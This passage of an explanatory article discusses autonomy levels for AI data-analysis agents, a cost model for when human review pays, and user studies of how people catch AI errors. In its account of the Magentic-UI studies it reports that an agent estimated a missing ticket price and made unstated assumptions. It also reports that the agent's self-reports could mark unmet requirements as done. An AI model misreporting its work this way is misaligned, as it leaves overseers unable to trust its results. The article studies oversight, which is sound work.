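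An L4 agent works without supervision and doesn't need to be asked a question. It monitors the company's data and, for example, investigates when it detects a fall in active customers. An L5 agent would invent new methods of analysis instead of applying existing ones.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, turned the scale into a tutorial for SIGMOD, a leading database conference. They identify the moves from L2 to L3 and from L3 to L4 as crucial. At L3, the agent takes over the main responsibility for the task and the person reviews its plans and outcomes. At L4, that supervision ends. They describe several research systems as "Proto-L3". These systems typically work in constrained settings with carefully chosen tools and data.

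The scale has two weaknesses for someone choosing a setting. At L4, an agent works unsupervised and finds its own problems, but products can offer one without the other. Nobody supervises the count of active customers while it runs every Monday in Genie Code, but a person wrote the prompt, so it doesn't fit L3 or L4 well. The scale also shifts responsibility from people to agents as the levels rise, until at L4 people "delegate full responsibility". A company that publishes a wrong customer count can't pass the blame to its software, and Databricks tells its users that they remain responsible for reviewing results. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that assigning responsibility becomes both more important and more challenging as autonomy increases.

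### The user's role and the organisation's permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by what remains for the user to do. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. Their five levels correspond to five roles:

- **Operator.** The analyst plans the work and writes the query, and the agent suggests completions.
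- **Collaborator.** Both can plan and do the work. The analyst might define "active" and leave the chart to the agent.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks the analyst for knowledge and preferences, such as which definition the company uses.
- **Approver.** The agent makes those choices itself and asks only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
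- **Observer.** The analyst can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

For the shop, the step from consultant to approver matters most. An agent that consults the analyst may learn the right rule before it counts anyone, whereas an agent that only seeks approval may never mention the rule. Consultation helps only if the agent asks somebody who knows the answer, and the sales director may not. Feng and colleagues therefore want such agents to know something about what their users can usefully contribute. They think the approver role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they worry that approvers who lose interest will approve requests without properly checking them.

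Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how much user involvement an agent needs. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it misses a chosen accuracy target, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who can approve or reject steps, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. A data team could do this with business questions whose answers it already knows. Feng and colleagues also propose that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and that the agent need a new certificate when its tools change, for example if it can now alter a database.

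*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a group at the oil company ExxonMobil, takes the separation of ability and autonomy further. It gives every system two ratings, one from C1 to C5 for what it can do and one from A1 to A5 for what the organisation allows. The capability rating caps the permitted level. Reviewers choose a level within that cap after considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who would answer for a failure. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the agent does small tasks only when a person calls on it, the company has to redesign the system.

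Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One looks for gaps in drilling data, traces their cause and starts jobs to fill them. It can run this whole process at level C4, but the company keeps it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because a badly run job could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It writes and runs database queries, reads equipment drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It is rated C3 but has permission only for A2, where it gives advice and people do the rest. A wrong choice of equipment is hard to reverse once the equipment is down a well.

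The second case is closer to business analytics. Zheng and colleagues argue that a failure at A2 is a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch. But they also say that nobody can independently verify this system's outputs against an external ground truth, so reviewers are likely to miss some of its mistakes.

The next table places one arrangement on all five scales. The director asks for the number of active customers, and the agent chooses the rule, runs the query without asking and reports the total.

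| Scale | What rises with the level | Where the arrangement falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer's share of one decision | 7 of 10 for running the query; 8 for the rule, if the answer leaves it out |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Automation within each of four stages | High for acquisition and analysis; no decision or outside action yet |
| Zhu and colleagues | The agent's share of planning, execution and responsibility | L2 if a person designed the workflow, L3 if the agent did |
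| Feng and colleagues | The agent's independence from the user | Level 4 of 5, approver |
| Zheng and colleagues | What the organisation permits | A2 of 5, advice only |

The arrangement ranks near the top of Feng and colleagues' five-point scale, which is based on how little the agent involves the user. It ranks near the bottom of Zheng and colleagues' five-point scale, which is based mainly on what the agent may do to the world outside the conversation. A buyer told that a product operates at "level 2" therefore needs to know which scale is meant.

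### Does one slider hide several judgements?

The "slider of autonomy" that Golden Analytics advertises invites the same objection that led from ten levels to four stages. Before the launch, datadoodle put it to founder Francois Ajenstat that data analysis consists of distinct judgements, each with its own complexity and its own consequences if it goes wrong. The article's examples were framing the problem and inferring causes. Suppose the director wants to know whether December's sale won lasting customers, but asks for the number of active customers. The agent may count them correctly and still not show whether the customers won in the sale stayed.

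Ajenstat replied, "I don't think there's a black and white answer." He said the AI takes away some of the drudgery, while the human stays and the work remains visible. His reply doesn't dispute that an analysis contains several judgements, but it makes the user responsible for looking through the work and finding the one that went wrong. For an analyst who knows the company's definitions, being able to see the work may be enough.

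Ajenstat could have made a stronger defence by pointing to how Golden works. Its users set the level of autonomy with each request, so they can choose a different level for each judgement. An analyst can write the definition of an active customer by hand, ask for a suggested chart and let the AI do the formatting. The objection is stronger when a user uploads a file and asks for a finished dashboard, because that one request leaves both the definition and the formatting to the AI.

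A single scale also has the advantage of being simple. Zheng and colleagues used only five levels, partly because people who find a framework too complex may apply it inconsistently or ignore it. Separate controls for tables, definitions, joins, dates and charts would address datadoodle's objection, but most users would probably leave all five at their defaults. How much users lose by having only one slider depends on what is at stake, and the inequality below can be used to estimate it.

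### When a review pays

Suppose the agent has given its answer, and the director can either use it at once or have an analyst review it first. Six quantities determine which option is cheaper on average:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *d*, the chance that the review catches the error if there is one
- *C*, the cost of using a wrong answer
- *r*, the cost of the review
- *f*, the chance that the reviewer objects to a correct answer
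- *k*, the cost of such a false alarm, for example the time spent recomputing a figure that was right

Without a review, the average cost is *p·C*. With a review, the director always pays *r*. Some errors still get through, which costs *p·(1−d)·C* on average, and false alarms add *(1−p)·f·k*. The review is therefore worth having when

*p·C > r + p·(1−d)·C + (1−p)·f·k*

Subtracting *p·(1−d)·C* from both sides gives a simpler form:

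***p·d·C > r + (1−p)·f·k***

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the average cost of the review. If a caught error still costs money to fix, *C* should be the loss avoided minus the cost of the fix.

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic clear, although experimenters have measured how often people catch AI errors, and Anthropic has published accuracy and cost figures for its own analytics agent. Suppose a review takes half an hour of an analyst's time and costs $40. The agent is wrong 5% of the time, and the review catches 60% of its errors. Leaving out false alarms for now, 3% of reviews (5% × 60%), or about one in 33, prevent a mistake. A review is therefore worth its cost if a wrong answer would cost more than $40 ÷ 0.03, or about $1,333.

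If the director is merely curious, a wrong number might waste $100 worth of time. The review would save $3 on average and cost $40, so the director should skip it. But suppose the number decides who gets a $10 voucher, and a mistake gives vouchers to 100,000 people who shouldn't get one. If 2% of them use it, the mistake costs $20,000. The review then saves $600 on average, so it is worth the $40.

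Suppose the vendor improves the agent so that it is wrong only 1% of the time. The review then pays for itself only if an error would cost more than about $6,667, because most reviews now find nothing. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, since a better agent will probably stop making the obvious mistakes first. Reviewers who rarely find anything may also read less carefully. If the review now catches only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to about $13,333.

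| Chance of error (*p*) | Chance of catching it (*d*) | Review pays above, without false alarms | Review pays above, if *f* = 10% and *k* = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $1,333 | $1,650 |
| 1% | 60% | $6,667 | $8,317 |
| 1% | 30% | $13,333 | $16,633 |

Skipping reviews can therefore be sensible as an agent improves. If a wrong figure would cost $5,000, and we again ignore false alarms, the average cost per question with the older agent is $250 without a review and $140 with one. With the improved agent, it is $50 without a review and $60 with one, at the same 60% detection rate. A director who drops the review once the agent has improved saves $10 per question compared with keeping it, and $90 compared with reviewing the older agent's work.

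False alarms raise the thresholds only moderately in this example, but they make up most of what reviewers report. When the agent is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 1,000 reviews produce six justified objections and 99 unjustified ones. Colleagues who see this pattern may start to ignore the reviewer, and the six errors the reviewer caught would then go uncorrected. Feng and colleagues allow for an extreme case in which the material is so complex that user intervention makes the result worse. The right side of the inequality then exceeds the left, even if the review itself costs nothing.

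### Choosing how much to check

Users can usually choose between a quick check and a thorough one. If an analyst has three kinds of review available for the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the best is the one with the largest value of *p·d·C* − *r*. This example again uses invented figures and assumes no false alarms.

| Review | Cost | Share of errors caught | Best choice when a wrong answer costs |
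|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | Less than $400 |
| A glance at the dates and the definition | $5 | 25% | $400 to $2,000 |
| Reading the query | $40 | 60% | $2,000 to about $10,700 |
| Recomputing the figure independently | $200 | 90% | More than about $10,700 |

When the only alternative was no review, reading the query was worth its cost above $1,333. With the glance as an option, reading the query becomes the best choice only at $2,000, because the glance is better value below that. A product that shows the date range and the definition next to each answer makes the glance cheaper, so some checking becomes worthwhile even for minor questions. Ajenstat's point about visible work matters most here.

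The same method can estimate how much a user loses by having a single slider instead of separate settings. Suppose a request involves three judgements, about the definition, the query and the chart, and an error in either of the first two would cost $2,000. A colleague in finance can check the definition for $10. The agent gets the definition wrong 4% of the time, and the colleague would notice 90% of those errors, so the check gains a net $62 on average. Checking the query costs $60, with a 2% chance of error and a 50% chance of catching it, so it loses $40. Checking the chart loses $1, because a misleading axis does little harm. A user with separate settings would check only the definition and gain $62. A user whose slider allows only all three checks or none would choose all three and gain $21.

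The difference nearly disappears when the stakes are high or low. If errors in the definition or the query would cost $20,000, both checks are easily worth their cost, and checking everything is only $1 worse than the ideal. If the errors would cost $200, none of the checks is worth its cost, and the slider's lowest review setting is the right one. The objection to a single slider therefore matters most for moderately important questions, which may well be the majority in an ordinary company.

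### How errors build up over many steps

The *p* in the inequality refers to the finished answer, which is usually less reliable than each step behind it. If an agent takes ten steps, each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For twenty steps it is about 82%, and for fifty about 61%. For all ten steps to be right 99% of the time, each would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

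A user who has watched the agent do single steps well may trust the whole analysis too much. If any wrong step spoils the result, the chance of an error, *p*, rises from 1% for one step to almost 10% for ten. A $40 review that catches 60% of errors is then worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $700, instead of $6,667. However, the review may cost more than $40 and catch fewer errors, since ten steps take longer to read than one and errors are harder to find among them.

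Data work is especially prone to this problem because each step uses the output of the one before. Zhu and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which a misread table structure leads to a wrong query, then a misleading analysis and finally a bad decision. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues limit each specialist agent to three or four steps because they consider language models less reliable over longer chains. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, four steps would all succeed about 96% of the time. But a request to find and repair a data gap passes through three specialists, so it takes nine to twelve steps, which would all succeed roughly 90% of the time.

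The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent detects and corrects its own mistakes. It can do this when the database returns an error message, but a silent error gives it no such cue. The 99% should therefore be calculated from the errors that remain after the agent's own corrections.

People can also limit the build-up by checking early. A mistake in the definition takes a few minutes to fix if the shop's finance team catches it before the agent does anything else. Once the agent has used the definition to produce a count, a chart and a mailing list, somebody has to redo all three.

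### When software should act, ask or wait

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a program he built at Microsoft to work with Outlook's email and calendar. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the chance that the user would want to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then opened the calendar with a draft appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or waited.

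Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1 and had the program pick the option with the highest average value. Suppose the director has just received the number of active customers, and the agent could add it to the company dashboard without being told to. The values might be as follows (invented again):

| | The director wants this | The director does not want this |
|---|---|---|
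| Add the figure | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Let *q* be the chance that the director wants the figure there. Adding it is worth *q* × 1.0 + (1−*q*) × 0.2 on average, and the other rows work the same way. If the agent can't ask, it should add the figure whenever *q* exceeds 57%. If it can ask, it should do nothing when *q* is below about 29%, ask when *q* is between 29% and 86%, and add the figure when *q* is above 86%.

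The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers it. If outside contractors can read the dashboard, the value of an unwanted post might fall from 0.2 to 0, raising the threshold for acting to 89%. An agent that was 87% sure would then ask before posting the figure, whereas it would post without asking if contractors couldn't read the dashboard.

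In 1999, LookOut let users adjust its autonomy by entering their own values for the outcomes or just setting the two thresholds. Genie Code and CoCo instead offer a short list of named modes. These are easier to understand, but users cannot directly tell the agent to act only when it is nearly certain.

Horvitz's rule and the review inequality both compare average costs, but under different uncertainties. LookOut had to infer what the user wanted, while a reviewer has to find out whether an answer is correct. An agent can infer with high confidence that the director wants a count and still count wrongly. The two problems overlap when a question is ambiguous, as with "last quarter" or "active". In such cases, Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. An analytics agent could likewise report 300,000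 customers under one definition and 400,000 under another, and let the director choose.

LookOut also had an advantage over analytics agents because its users could see a wrong appointment on the screen and correct it. The program kept learning from whether users opened their calendars after reading a message. If an analytics agent learned from whether users objected to its numbers, it would count every error they didn't notice as a success.

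### What the inequality leaves out

Few users know *p* or *d*, but they need only the product *p·d*, which is the share of reviews that find a real error. If the shop's analysts have logged 100 reviews and found three real errors, *p·d* is about 3%, and a $40 review breaks even when an error would cost about $1,333. But that 3% could come from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers who catch 60% of its errors, or from an agent that is wrong 30% of the time and reviewers who catch 10%. In the second case, 27% of all answers are wrong and get past review. The inequality gives the same result in both cases, although the second company urgently needs better reviewers or a better agent.

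A data team can tell the two apart only by independently recomputing a sample of answers, and a small sample proves little. If all 50 answers in a sample are right, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 correct answers in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. In LookOut's manual mode, users could have the system display a red check mark whenever it would have acted by itself. A data team could similarly gather evidence with less extra work by having an agent answer questions that analysts are answering anyway, then comparing the results before anyone relies on the agent. The inequality counts only a review's benefit to the answer being checked, so it undervalues reviews that help a company learn how far to trust its agent.

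The cost of an error, *C*, is also uncertain, because it can rise after the director has decided to skip the review. A figure looked up out of curiosity may be on a slide for investors three weeks later, so the user needs to decide again whether to review it when its purpose changes.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose 100 managers each ask a question about active customers, a mistake would cost each of them $500, and there is a 1% chance that the shared definition in the semantic layer is wrong. Each manager who applies the inequality alone will skip the $40 review, because at a 60% detection rate it saves that manager only $3 on average. But a wrong definition would make all 100 answers wrong, and one person who caught it in time would protect everyone, so a single review saves the company $300 on average. Somebody responsible for the definition should pay for the review, since no individual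 manager has a reason to.

A second review is less useful when both reviewers' mistakes have the same cause. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors would together miss only 16% if their mistakes were independent. But if both learned the same outdated definition of an active customer, they will miss the same errors, and the second review will add almost nothing. A second AI model that reads the same faulty documentation as the first could fail in the same way.

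Finally, *d* depends on past choices. Parasuraman and colleagues listed loss of skill among the main effects designers should consider, and Feng and colleagues recommend the operator and collaborator roles partly because people learn by doing the work. An analyst who stops reading queries because the agent is nearly always right will probably be slower and less accurate at checking an important one. The shop saves $40 a question immediately, but it may not notice the loss of skill until it needs someone to check a figure for its investors. A company could slow this decline by having analysts answer a few questions a month without the agent, which would also give it independent answers to compare with the agent's.

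## Experiments that fix how much the AI does

A company can rarely measure how often its reviewers catch an error, because it doesn't know which of its answers were wrong. Researchers can measure this by giving people an analysis with known faults, fixing how much the AI does and how much of its work people see, and counting how many of the faults they find.

### Automation that works and automation that fails

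Researchers ran experiments of this kind on flying, air traffic control and plant operation long before anyone asked a language model questions about data. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) expect such experiments to show that the more a machine does, the better people and machine perform together while it works, and the worse they perform when it fails. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

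Members of the same group had tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few reported the size of their effects, so the group ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment and calculated the ranking's correlation with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while it worked (0.51, from 16 experiments), but with worse performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments).

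The trade-off was steepest between versions that only gathered and analysed information and versions that also chose what to do. The figures for that comparison were 0.68 and −0.90, although the second seems to be based on just two experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the evidence comes from students. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation made routine performance worse in that experiment, improved it in one with airline pilots, and made no difference in the other two. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed operators worked through realistic scenarios in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation improved the operators' awareness of the situation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the effect may hold for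 simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but see little evidence for it in complex work.

Wickens and colleagues concede the shortage of professionals but dispute the new experiment. A valve in the plant failed, but the software guiding the operators kept working, so nobody had to cope with a faulty aid. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the operators' own ratings did show the expected loss of involvement. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for complex work.

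Other experiments support these findings. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people ran a simulated air traffic control task. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, people with less automation resolved it faster. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested expert operators at three levels of automation in a complex simulation and report that some of the laboratory findings held up.

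It is hard to say how much of this applies to data analysis, because the evidence is weakest for professionals doing complex work, as analysts do. The failure result in the meta-analysis also concerns complete breakdowns, after which people had to take over, rather than silent errors. It is therefore more relevant to whether an analyst can write a query after a year without practice than to whether anyone will notice that a figure of 400,000 should be 300,000.

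### Two early studies of AI data analysis

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 employees of a large software company check analyses by Code Interpreter, an early data tool from OpenAI. The participants had to imagine that an intern had asked the AI a question and wasn't sure about the answer. They could read the AI's explanation and code, and open the data tables behind each step.

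Eight of the ten tasks contained a mistake that the AI had actually made. In one, a mistake similar to the missing DISTINCT, the AI was asked how many flights arrive in a city and counted rows of bookings instead of separate flights. In another, it listed the five best-rated Nivea products but overlooked everything sold under the name "Nivea Men".

Gu and colleagues distinguish people who ask what the AI did from people who ask whether the data make sense, and participants often focused on what the AI did. One person working on the flights question noticed a problem in the written explanation before turning to the data. This order makes some mistakes easier to find than others. Someone who follows the procedure can see that the AI counted bookings, but a step that selects products with the brand name "Nivea" looks right until they see the other brand names in the table.

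In a companion study, *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?* (2023), a hidden researcher played the part of the AI and offered analysts suggestions for planning and carrying out an analysis, to learn which ones they preferred. Neither study compared different degrees of user control.

Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. Eighteen people used three versions of an AI analysis tool, doing two tasks with each. The chat version did the whole task and then took follow-up requests. The stepwise version stopped after each step and showed its assumptions beside the code, and the user could edit both. The phasewise version presented all its assumptions first, then a plan, then the code, and let the user edit each before it went on.

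Every task had two traps in the data, such as a budget column that needed cleaning. The researchers ran each task ten times on every version and confirmed that the AI failed every time without help. Participants knew that finding the mistakes was their job. When they said they had finished, the researcher checked the result and gave a hint if a problem remained.

| Version | Hints needed in 36 tasks | Tasks not completed | Average time |
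|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 13 | 1 | 9 min 3 s |
| Stepwise | 8 | 4 | 9 min 48 s |
| Phasewise | 10 | 2 | 10 min 58 s |

In all, participants declared a task finished 31 times while a problem remained. They needed the fewest hints with the stepwise version, but the differences in hints and time are small enough to be chance, and the times are rough because participants talked as they worked. The clear differences were in how participants felt. They reported more control with the stepwise and phasewise versions and found it easier to check and correct the AI's work. One participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step, which is reasonable only if the inspections catch the errors.

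The stepwise and phasewise versions also let people run side queries without disturbing the main analysis. Participants ran 82 of them, about three quarters to understand the data. The phasewise version showed summary statistics for each column, which helped one participant spot at once that some Korean dramas had the genre "Unknown". But people found the amount of information on the screen more overwhelming than in the chat version.

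For both studies, the researchers picked tasks that the models of the time failed, and a current agent might well notice "Nivea Men" by itself. The results can't show how often today's agents fail, but how people check the AI's work may have changed less than the models have.

### Taking part while the agent works

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that checking a finished result comes too late, because by then the agent has built each decision on the one before. They built Pista, an add-in for Microsoft Excel, to test the idea of having people take part while the agent is still working.

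Eight people first tried an early version that stopped at every step, described it and highlighted the cells it had changed. They had 15 minutes to work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse. They liked the pauses, but the descriptions did not explain why the agent had chosen one option over another, and the highlighting showed which values had changed but not the formula behind them. Five of the eight hesitated to correct a step because they couldn't predict how that would affect later ones. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should check.

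The finished Pista tries to address these complaints. Before it starts, it lists decisions the user may care about, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can edit the list. It then stops only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop it shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. A lookup formula that changes 500 cells therefore appears as one formula to check. Sabouri and colleagues call this a "semantic diff", and it is a plausible answer to what a diff should look like in data work. If the user corrects a step that others depend on, Pista redoes the later steps on a separate branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

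Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts took part in the main experiment. Each did one task with Pista and another with a stripped-down version of the same agent, which changed the spreadsheet immediately and then summarised what it had done. One task involved calculating revenue weighted by the probability of each sale and removing duplicates that differed only in capitalisation. Each task had five requirements.

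| Average | With Pista | With the stripped-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems noticed per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent had done | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per request to the agent | 12.9 | 27.6 |

People who used Pista explained the agent's work in more detail and made shorter requests, and both differences were statistically significant. The explanations may have been more detailed partly because Pista names and describes each formula on the screen, which gives people more to repeat. Still, people who can say what a formula does are better able to object to it.

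The evidence on errors is weaker. Over all 16 sessions, the averages work out to 34 problems noticed with Pista and 28 without, and Sabouri and colleagues do not present this difference as significant. The count includes problems that the software flagged. Several participants said Pista's opening list had pointed out discrepancies they would have missed, so part of any gain came from the software's own checks. Noticing more problems hardly improved the spreadsheets, which met about half the requirements with or without Pista.

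Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their experiment can't quite show this, because Pista differed from the other agent not only in timing but also in displaying formulas, answering questions and suggesting edits. A fairer test would give the same formulas and explanations to people who see only the finished spreadsheet. If they found as many problems as Pista's users did, the pauses would be unnecessary.

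The pauses also take time, but Sabouri and colleagues report no completion times. Participants sent fewer requests with Pista, which would save some typing, but they had to read each step and click to continue. One participant trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". They meant this as praise, and checking less would have been a benefit if Pista's spreadsheets had been more accurate.

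### Checking the work afterwards

Many people want to start an agent, do something else and look at the result later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve that later check. Their agent, Magentic-UI, finds information by operating a web browser and leaves a trace of its plan, actions and screenshots of the pages it visited. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

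In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace to check the agent's work. They gave the agent three tasks at once and could change its plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, their joint results were wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

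The aquarium task is the closest to a business question. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. Only two people in the whole study noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington state, which also affects the price. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer seemed odd.

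In the second study, people used three kinds of summary to judge answers the agent had already produced: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification. The specification contained a checklist of requirements for a correct answer and a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
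|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s |

People who had the specification did best but took over two minutes longer. The comparison is only exploratory, because each summary came with its own tasks, some of which may have been easier. The participants' reasons are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked logical, or that they would have done the same. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it read the wrong line there.

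In the third study, a controlled comparison, twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface that linked a specification to the trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each. The new interface had quite different effects on time, confidence and accuracy.

**Time.** Average time fell slightly overall, from 233 to 221 seconds, and from 271 to 230 seconds when people correctly identified a wrong answer. With so few participants, even the larger drop could be due to chance.

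**Accuracy.** People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 with the new interface. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases. The small gain came entirely from correct answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The share of errors caught, 54%, is slightly below the 60% assumed in the earlier example of a $40 review.

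**Confidence.** Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new interface. This is the only difference in the study whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. When they accepted a correct answer, their average confidence was slightly lower with the new interface (4.7) than with the ordinary trace (5.0).

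The change in confidence would matter in an office. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, so a company could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer had doubts. With the new interface, people were about equally sure of both, so their doubts would no longer help identify which answers to recheck.

The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account in its trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick.

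Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task again themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar. Several participants said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### How much of this is automation bias?

In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant noticed that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. A participant in the third study admitted to switching off mentally when using such systems.

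But many of the people who missed errors did check the work. In the third study, they often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked a mistake elsewhere. Showing them where the agent had guessed would probably help more than telling them to be more careful.

To measure automation bias, researchers need a comparison group who did the same tasks without the AI, because people also make mistakes on their own. None of the data studies above had such a group, so the 11 wrong answers out of 24 that people accepted don't measure automation bias.

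Sabouri and colleagues cite experiments that tried to counter the bias with software that forced people to think first. People relied less on wrong AI answers when using it, but they preferred the less demanding software, with which they did worse. Vendors that choose default settings by customer satisfaction may therefore choose settings that lead to worse results. Sabouri and colleagues also cite research in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users. Approving a plan in advance, as users do in Snowflake's Plan mode, may therefore reassure them more than it should.

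### What counts as an error?

Two experiments from other kinds of work varied the AI's share of the task more directly. Both show how much the result can depend on what the researchers measured.

*The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's student project at PFH Private University Göttingen, had 160 people register for exams on a purpose-built website. One group chose the exams by hand, another got a suggestion they could change, and for the third the system chose and the user accepted or rejected the result. The median time was 27 seconds in the first group, 18 in the second and 11 in the third, excluding one 49-minute session. In the manual group, 45% of people gave up, compared with 17% in the group with the most automation.

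Errors also fell, but the project counted an error only when the website reported that a selection broke a rule, so validly registering for the wrong exam did not count. The project is decent evidence that automation saves time on a simple form, but it does not show whether people got the results they wanted.

In *The fine line between automation and augmentation in website usability evaluation*, people looked for usability problems on a website with an AI tool set to one of three levels of automation. With full automation, they made fewer correct classifications on average (1.5, against 2.4 and 2.3 at the other two levels) and more errors of omission (28.6, against 23.8 and 23.6). The drop in correct classifications is better evidence against full automation than the rise in omissions. The average numbers of omissions and false negatives, which the researchers counted separately, add up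 to exactly 30 under full automation and exactly 25 at each of the other levels, so nearly all of the increase in omissions seems to come from this difference in totals.

### Does more involvement catch more errors?

People may catch a few more errors when an agent works step by step than when it does everything at once. Two experiments compared these approaches. People using the step-by-step version received eight hints instead of 13 in one experiment and noticed 34 problems instead of 28 in the other. Neither difference is statistically reliable, and people didn't complete more of the work correctly in either experiment.

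The experiments are also too small to rule out a useful effect. Suppose a setting raised the share of errors people catch from 54% to 70%, so that they missed about a third fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a researcher would need people to judge about 140 wrong answers under each condition, but the third Magentic-UI study had 24.

None of these experiments reports detection rates for each type of error, so conclusions about which errors people catch have to rest on individual cases. Those cases suggest that stopping at each step helps people catch mistakes that are visible in the step, such as a wrong formula. One of Pista's users said the step-by-step explanations had drawn their attention to a formatting rule they wouldn't have thought to check. Stopping helps less when the mistake involves something the agent never looked at or mentioned, such as a second brand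 name or a ticket price it couldn't find. A list of assumptions or a summary of the data is more useful in those cases, because it gives people something they can disagree with.

For the imaginary shop, a pause before the query runs might reveal the missing DISTINCT, but the director would be more likely to question the definition if the answer included the line "orders not yet shipped are excluded".

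The extra time appears modest in the studies that measured it. Compared with the chat version, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' stepwise tool added 45 seconds to a task of about nine minutes, and their phasewise tool added almost two minutes. Checking a finished answer took just under four minutes in the third Magentic-UI study. At the $80 an hour implied by the earlier example, such a check costs about $5, so one that catches half of the errors can be worth doing even for fairly minor questions.

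People would probably catch fewer errors in ordinary work, though. Participants had good reason to keep looking, because half of the answers in that study were wrong and the AI in the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues always failed without help. They did not have to stay alert through weeks of correct answers.

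## Experiments in which people choose how much the AI does

Analytics products let users choose the autonomy level, so the results depend on how well users choose. A well-calibrated user would change the level when the AI becomes more or less reliable, or when a mistake would have more or less serious consequences. They would also pick a level that gives nearly the best result available.

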